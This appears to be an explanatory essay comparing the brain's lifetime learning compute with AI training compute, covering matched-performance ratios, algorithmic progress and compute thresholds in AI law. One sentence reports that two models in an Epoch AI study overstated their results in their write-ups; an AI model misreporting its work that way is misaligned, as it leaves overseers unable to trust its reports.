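Grok 4 can answer questions on more subjects than anyone alive, but it cannot cook a meal or look after a child. Because Grok 4 and people learn different things, its compute ratio of 500 does not show that the brain learns 500 times more efficiently.

### Fixing the level of performance first

The *matched-performance ratio* starts from a stated human level of performance. It is the least training compute with which an AI method reaches that level, C*, divided by the human lifetime total:

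M = C* ÷ (F × T)

F is the brain rate and T is the learning span, as before. If M is 100, the method needs 100 times as much computation as a person to learn the same thing. If M is below 1, the method is more efficient than the brain.

The raw ratio depends on how much computation a developer uses, so training for twice as long to get a somewhat better model doubles the ratio even though the method is no more or less efficient. The matched-performance ratio changes only when somebody finds a better method.

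Measuring C* properly would require training models of many sizes by the same method and testing each against people. Existing models give rougher limits. If a model reaches the human level, its training compute was enough, so its raw ratio is an upper limit on M. If a model falls short, and more training of the same kind would close the gap, its raw ratio is a lower limit.

An error in the brain rate affects M as much as it affects the raw ratio. M also depends heavily on which ability people choose to compare.

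### Written language

Cannell arrived at 10^24 FLOP for the brain's language areas by assuming that they make up about a tenth of the brain. GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train and Chinchilla took 6 × 10^23. If these models used language as well as people do, M was at most 0.3 for GPT-3's method and 0.6 for Chinchilla's, so deep learning was already more efficient than the brain.

Cannell cites brain-imaging studies in which a language model's internal activity predicted activity in people's language areas, on some tests as accurately as the noise in the recordings allowed. This suggests that brains and models represent sentences in similar ways, but the studies did not test how well either writes. Cannell assigns the abilities that the models lacked to other regions, such as the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex. This makes his comparison hard to disprove, because he can attribute almost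 any weakness in a model to a region he did not count.

The human figure also depends on the brain rate. Cannell's 10^24 assumes 10^16 dense operations per second for the whole brain.

| Whole-brain rate | Language areas over 10^9 seconds | Ratio for GPT-3 | Ratio for Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP/s (Cannell, dense) | 10^24 FLOP | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s (Carlsmith's central figure) | 10^23 FLOP | 3 | 6 |
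| 10^14 FLOP/s (Cannell, sparse) | 10^22 FLOP | 30 | 60 |

Developers have since matched Chinchilla with less computation. In 2024 Microsoft trained phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, on 3.3 trillion tokens, using about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, phi-3-mini scores 117 and Chinchilla 111. At Carlsmith's central rate, M for language at Chinchilla's level is therefore at most about 0.75. The index mostly reflects answers to test questions, and Microsoft trained phi-3-mini partly on text written by other models, so the comparison does not clearly favor deep learning. Still, it gives little sign that the brain needs hundreds of times less computation.

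The brain's advantage in data is much clearer. Cannell estimates that an adult has taken in the equivalent of roughly a billion tokens of language, so phi-3-mini trained on about 3,300 times as many. The model used 2.3 × 10^10 FLOP per token. A tenth of a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs 10^23 FLOP over 10^9 seconds, or 10^14 FLOP per token, which is 4,400 times as many. The model's larger number of tokens therefore roughly offsets its smaller amount of computation per token. People who say that the brain is thousands of times more efficient often mean that it learns from fewer words, and the factor for operations can be completely different.

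### An expert's work

Software is the best-measured field. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimization tasks.

A programmer in their early thirties has used about 10^24 FLOP over their lifetime. For any task that a typical Claude model of 2026 does as well as that programmer, M is at most 100, because most of those models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The models that can complete the longest tasks may be exceptions. Nesov's working figure for Claude Fable 5 is 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which would raise the limit to 300. M is probably below these limits, since the model also learned law, chemistry and French in the same training run. However, METR's 27-hour time horizon is based on a 50% success rate, and a good employee is more reliable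 than that.

In mathematics, AI has gone beyond what most experts can do. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, 2026). The result also settles two other central conjectures in analysis. According to Retraction Watch, earlier that month the company had posted solutions or partial progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems it had given to an unreleased model.

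Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate M for these results, because the company has not published the model's training compute. The human total is also unclear. When every specialist in a field has failed to prove something, a single lifetime of compute is too low an estimate of what a human proof would take. Gwern counts all the pupils behind one Go champion for the same reason. The matched-performance ratio also excludes the computation spent on the problem itself. A mathematician who works on a proof for a year adds only 3 × 10^22 FLOP, about 3% of the lifetime total.

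Models have done much worse at inventing new methods of training AI. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, with thousands of dollars to spend on experiments (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, October 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

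If more training of the same kind would have let Fable 5 succeed, which is a big assumption, its raw ratio of about 300 is a lower limit on M for this kind of research. The human standard is also high, because Epoch AI chose a method that had worked, and many researchers would fail to match it too.

These results may differ partly because some work is easier for a computer to check. A program can test whether code runs or whether each step of a formal proof follows from the last, so developers can create huge numbers of practice problems and reward correct answers. Finding a better training method requires expensive experiments and judgement about which ones to run, and the results are noisy. M could therefore be low for one part of an expert's job and very high for another.

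### One model for many specialities

Because one model covers many people's specialities, dividing its whole training compute by one expert's lifetime total overstates how much computation each speciality takes.

If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP matches 20 specialists in different fields, counting a full lifetime for each gives a human total of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The ratio of model to human compute, M, then falls from 100 for a single lifetime to 5.

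Most of what the 20 specialists learned as children was the same, though. Counting the shared first 18 years only once, and the next 14 years separately for each person, gives

5.7 × 10^23 + 20 × (4.3 × 10^23) ≈ 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP

and M is about 11. Someone who wants to know what it takes to get a team should use the larger human total, because every specialist really did have to grow up. Someone who wants to know how good the brain's learning rule is should prefer the smaller one. The repetition happens because people cannot copy their childhoods into one another, which is a limit of biology and not of the learning rule.

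It is unclear whether a brain-like learner on a computer would escape that limit. Byrnes imagined running ten copies of a model resembling an eight-year-old's brain for an hour, each doing something different, such as reading about trucks or watching a baking show. He asked whether engineers could then combine everything the copies had learned into one model. Gwern replied that learning from many experiences at once should help, since each experience gives only a noisy indication of how to change the network. GPT-3's training algorithm already combined millions of tokens in each adjustment. Animals cannot merge their brains, so we cannot tell from them whether their learning rule would allow it. Byrnes agreed that running copies in parallel would be useful but did not know how much time it would save, because people have to learn some subjects in order, such as multiplication before advanced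 algebra.

### Everything an ordinary adult can do

An ordinary adult can't prove a conjecture in analysis, but can drive to an unfamiliar house, find the kitchen, calm a crying child and notice that the tap is leaking. No AI system has this range of abilities.

AI has probably come further in driving than in any other physical skill. Waymo found that its driverless cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). In the same month, California barred the cars from freeways because several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Most adults would have understood what the patrol cars were doing, even if they had never seen it before.

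A learner driver may need only 50 hours of practice. At 10^15 FLOP/s, that comes to 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP, a tiny part of the lifetime total. But the learner has already spent at least 16 years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. A fair comparison with a self-driving car's AI has to include most of that earlier learning, and the AI would also have to be able to use it for tasks other than driving.

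In 2022, Cannell expected robots to lag behind other AI because capable bodies are expensive and the chips small enough to fit inside them move data only about as fast as a honey bee's brain. More training would not solve either problem, so training compute may not be what holds robots back.

People also keep learning at work. A new employee who hears once that a particular customer hates phone calls can remember it for years. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after its release, so it has to keep what it learns on the job in notes or in the text it is processing. This works for a customer's preferences but is a poor substitute for the skill a nurse or an electrician gains over several years. Because people keep learning, an adult's abilities include what they will be able to do after another year in the job, which takes only 3 × 10^22 more FLOP.

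The table collects the limits for a brain rate of 10^15 FLOP/s. Those for software and research use Nesov's guess for Fable 5.

| Ability | AI evidence | Matched-performance ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Written language at Chinchilla's level | phi-3-mini succeeds with 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP | At most 0.75, counting a tenth of the brain |
| Checkable software tasks | Claude models succeed at many with 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP | At most 100 to 300 |
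| Inventing a training method | Fable 5 fell short with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Above 300, if more training would help |
| Everything an ordinary adult can do | Grok 4 fell short with 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Above 500 for 2025 methods, if they could reach it at all |

### How better methods reduce the compute required

*Algorithmic progress* means improvements in methods that let a model reach the same performance with less training compute. It lowers C*, and therefore M. Because the human lifetime total stays the same, the speed at which M falls doesn't depend on the brain rate.

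To measure the speed, researchers need to recognize equal performance in models released years apart, which is difficult because most benchmarks become too easy within months or years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, deal with this by putting models and benchmarks on one scale. In their approach, a model's score depends on the difference between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

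score = S(a × (capability − difficulty))

S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Researchers can compare two models that have no benchmark in common through other models that share benchmarks with each. The method makes no assumption about how capability depends on time or compute, so researchers can use it to study how the compute needed for a given capability has changed. Ho and colleagues estimate that this compute falls by about a factor of six each year.

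Two examples from Epoch AI's index are Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model that Microsoft trained on about 10 trillion tokens, and Gemma 3 27B, which Google trained on about 14 trillion. The standard rule gives their training compute.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Capabilities index | Raw ratio at 10^15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | 21 |
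| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 8 × 10^23 | 131 | 0.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 131 | 2.3 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147 | 500 |

Phi-4 came 21 months after GPT-4 and scored slightly higher with 25 times less compute, a reduction by a factor of about 6.3 per year. Gemma 3 came two years after GPT-4 and used nine times less compute, a reduction by a factor of about three per year. GPT-4's score is uncertain, with a range from 115 to 133, so the smaller models may only have equalled it.

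The raw ratio for the largest known run rose from 21 to 500 in the same period, while M fell from at most 21 to at most about 1 for whatever GPT-4 could do as well as a person. The brain's advantage can shrink while the raw ratio grows because developers need less computation for abilities models already had, but spend more to get new ones.

Some of the small models' efficiency comes from larger models. Microsoft used other language models to write much of Phi-4's training text, and Google trained Gemma 3 to imitate a stronger model. The training totals for Phi-4 and Gemma 3 exclude the compute used to create those other models. Someone starting without any large model might not be able to reach GPT-4's level with 8 × 10^23 FLOP.

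Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. He illustrates this with invented numbers for sparse models, which might save only 10% at 10^20 FLOP but make training four times more efficient at 10^25. Developers who discover such an improvement in a 10^26 FLOP run cannot assume that it would help in a run limited to a human lifetime's compute.

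The speed of progress also depends on the measure, and a gain in one does not bring the same gain in another. 机器之心 reports a METR analysis from November 2026 that found OpenAI's *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had been falling four to ten times faster since early 2026. General capability sped up much less. The sixfold figure covers performance on benchmarks, which include few physical tasks and little learning on the job.

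Better methods appear to have contributed more to recent AI progress than bigger training runs. Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years, and *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that algorithmic progress accounts for perhaps 60% to 80% of overall progress. These estimates cannot be very exact because some new methods work only with more compute.

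AI is now speeding up this research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a METR study of work at Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed most of the increase to AI's contribution to research. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI speeds up progress by only 15% to 20%, because faster engineering doesn't remove other limits, such as the compute available for experiments.

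Outsiders cannot easily settle the disagreement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence was also open to more than one interpretation.

### How much room for improvement the brain proves

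If a person can learn something with 10^24 FLOP and the best AI method needs 10^26, some method exists that is at least 100 times more efficient than today's. The brain is proof of this even if nobody knows how it works, just as birds were proof that heavier-than-air flight was possible.

The brain shows that more efficient learning is possible only if its compute rate is low enough. At 10^15 FLOP/s, it proves that anything an AI method needs 10^26 FLOP to learn can be learned with 100 times less compute. At 10^16 the proven reduction is a factor of ten, and at 10^17 the brain shows no possible reduction. Using the bell curve for the brain rate centred on 10^15, there is a 50% chance that the proven reduction is at least a factor of 100 and a 74% chance that it is at least a factor of ten. A high brain rate would not rule out better methods, but people would need other reasons to believe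 in them.

The proof also covers only a learner with the brain's inherited starting point, so researchers would have to reproduce whichever parts of it matter.

The brain does not set a limit on how efficient learning can be. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes describes two opposing views. One is that engineers should eventually do far better than the brain, because evolution never selected people for writing software or inventing technology. The other is that they will do worse for a long time, because evolution has filled the brain with finely adjusted machinery that programmers would struggle to copy. Byrnes mostly rejects the second view. He is not very sympathetic to the first either, because when people suggest a cleverer design for a mind, he usually thinks the brain already works that way or does something better. He sees perhaps a factor of two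 to gain from leaving out things like smell, and is more uncertain about how well the brain's algorithm suits silicon chips.

Christiano pointed out in 2018 that a program with a "brain" much smaller than an insect's can play chess far better than any human. Byrnes's rough numbers support this. A network with fewer than 50 million parameters can probably play at that level, while a honey bee has about a billion synapses. Christiano thought that science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but that nobody knows how much better. A mind as capable as a crow's but designed for science might outperform people at it.

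Byrnes expects that copying the brain too closely would waste computing power, as copying old video game consoles exactly does. The Super Nintendo of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer struggled to reproduce it exactly in real time on a 3-gigahertz PC, which ran a thousand times faster. Less exact programs had run most games well on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s.

In 2025, Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, used human learning to estimate how much further AI software could improve. It was studying the possibility of a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve the methods for building AI, the better systems improve those methods again, and progress speeds up even without more chips. How far this could go depends partly on how inefficient the methods are at the start. Forethought treated the computation in a human lifetime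 as a level of efficiency known to be possible, then allowed for learning methods better than the brain's.

The lifetime total is a sensible basis for estimating how much more efficient AI training could become, but how much of that improvement it accounts for depends on the assumed brain rate. If AI that can take over AI research needs 10^27 FLOP of training, a brain rate of 10^15 FLOP/s accounts for a 1,000-fold improvement, and a rate of 10^17 FLOP/s for a tenfold one. The rest of the estimate has to come from judgement about how far the brain is from the best possible learner, which is harder to support with evidence.

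### What if training were cheap?

At about 10^18 FLOP per dollar, the price of Grok 4's training, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs roughly $1 million. Thousands of organizations could pay for that, but deep learning runs of this size don't produce human-level AI, so they would need a different method.

Byrnes claimed there was a more than 25% chance that training would cost under $10 million if somebody first worked out the brain's learning algorithm.

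Byrnes also guessed that it would take three to six years to go from understanding the algorithm to training it on an industrial scale. He expected this to be faster than the seven years between AlexNet in 2012 and GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with over a billion parameters, in 2019, because the chips, the investment and many of the trained engineers would already be there. Research and failed attempts could easily cost more than the final run, as they do today.

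For a rough idea of the hardware, take 1,000 H100 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s:

10^24 FLOP ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds

That is 29 days, in which the learner would have to go through 32 years of experience, either by learning about 400 times faster than a person or by combining what parallel copies had learned. If neither worked, chips alone would not make the training quick.

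After training, the same 1,000 chips could run 400 copies of the learner at human speed if each needs 10^15 FLOP/s. In 2023, Byrnes considered 10^14 FLOP/s more than enough, partly because he allowed only one FLOP for each spike that reaches a synapse. He gave a 75% chance that, after a few years of work on the algorithm, a single 2023 gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 could run at human speed a mind as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. The median estimate of 108 forecasters on the website Metaculus, for a less demanding standard of human-level AI, was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or 3,000 times Byrnes's figure.

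Byrnes also noticed that brains need much less training compute than language models do, relative to the compute they use per second to run. Dividing the brain's lifetime total by its rate gives 10^9 seconds. Trinity Large took 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP/s to write at the speed of conversation, which gives 6.5 × 10^12 seconds, or 6,500 times as many. Byrnes extrapolated from the language models of 2023 and got a difference of about seven orders of magnitude, for which he had no good explanation. One possible reason is that brains learn from less data, and a learner that needs few examples can do a lot of computation on each while keeping the total low.

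If a gaming PC were enough, governments would find human-level AI very hard to control. Byrnes mentions that 130,000 of these graphics cards had already been sold, apparently mostly to individuals. He doubts it would help that a large company's cluster could still run much stronger AI than anyone's PC, because an AI's ability to design a pandemic doesn't depend on whether a stronger AI exists elsewhere. The companies with the strongest systems might not use them to protect everyone else, or might try and fail.

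### Compute thresholds in law

Several laws use training compute to decide which AI models need special oversight. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models took more than 10^25 FLOP to train (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, as 机器之心 reports. The US AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that the Trump administration withdrew in 2025, also used 10^26.

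A learner that needs 10^24 FLOP would use a tenth of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and a hundredth of the American threshold of 10^26. It would stay below the European threshold if the brain performs fewer than 10^16 FLOP/s, and below the American one if the brain performs fewer than 10^17. Anyone who discovered how to train AI with this little compute could build human-level AI without exceeding either threshold.

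That learner is hypothetical, but deep learning models already pose a milder version of the same problem for the thresholds. When European lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pretraining compute predicted a model's abilities fairly well. Epoch AI explains that developers now get much of their improvement from reasoning training, text written by other models, and training small models to imitate large ones, and that the rules often fail to count the compute these techniques use. With sixfold efficiency gains each year, matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years, well below the European threshold.

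In June 2026 Anthropic proposed US rules for developers that meet a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development (Anthropic, 2026). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (2026), the rules would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta. These developers would have to test their models, submit to independent evaluation and publish regular risk reports. Governments could block a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe.

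Anthropic co-founder McCandlish has since said that a threshold of 10^26 alone misses some capable models. IT之家 reports that he mentioned an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, that fell outside the rules for this reason. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects that an Anthropic-written bill with the 10^25 threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and harm start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He is right that more companies will pass 10^25 as chips get cheaper, and Kumar and Manning expected between 103 and 306 models above it by the end of 2028. But Anthropic's June proposal would exempt a small company until its revenue or research budget became very large. That exemption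 would also let a small company train a brain-like learner without oversight, wherever the compute threshold was set.

International agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters face a similar problem. backslashN worries about Plan A, a proposal to make algorithmic improvements public on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster big enough to use them dangerously. If frontier models need less than 10^26 FLOP, there are more such clusters to watch. Nesov replied that the number depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities take. If Fable 5 needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the methods of 2026 are three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than the plan's designers had thought, so a pause in development could not last as long.

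Lowering the threshold to 10^24 FLOP would not solve the problem. It would cover Gemma 3 27B, which is only slightly more capable than GPT-4, but miss a brain-like learner running at 10^14 FLOP/s, which would need only 10^23 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends that regulators update such thresholds over time and combine them with other measures. Anthropic acknowledges in its proposal that dangerous models may come to need less compute, and suggests that a threshold based on what models can do may eventually make sense.
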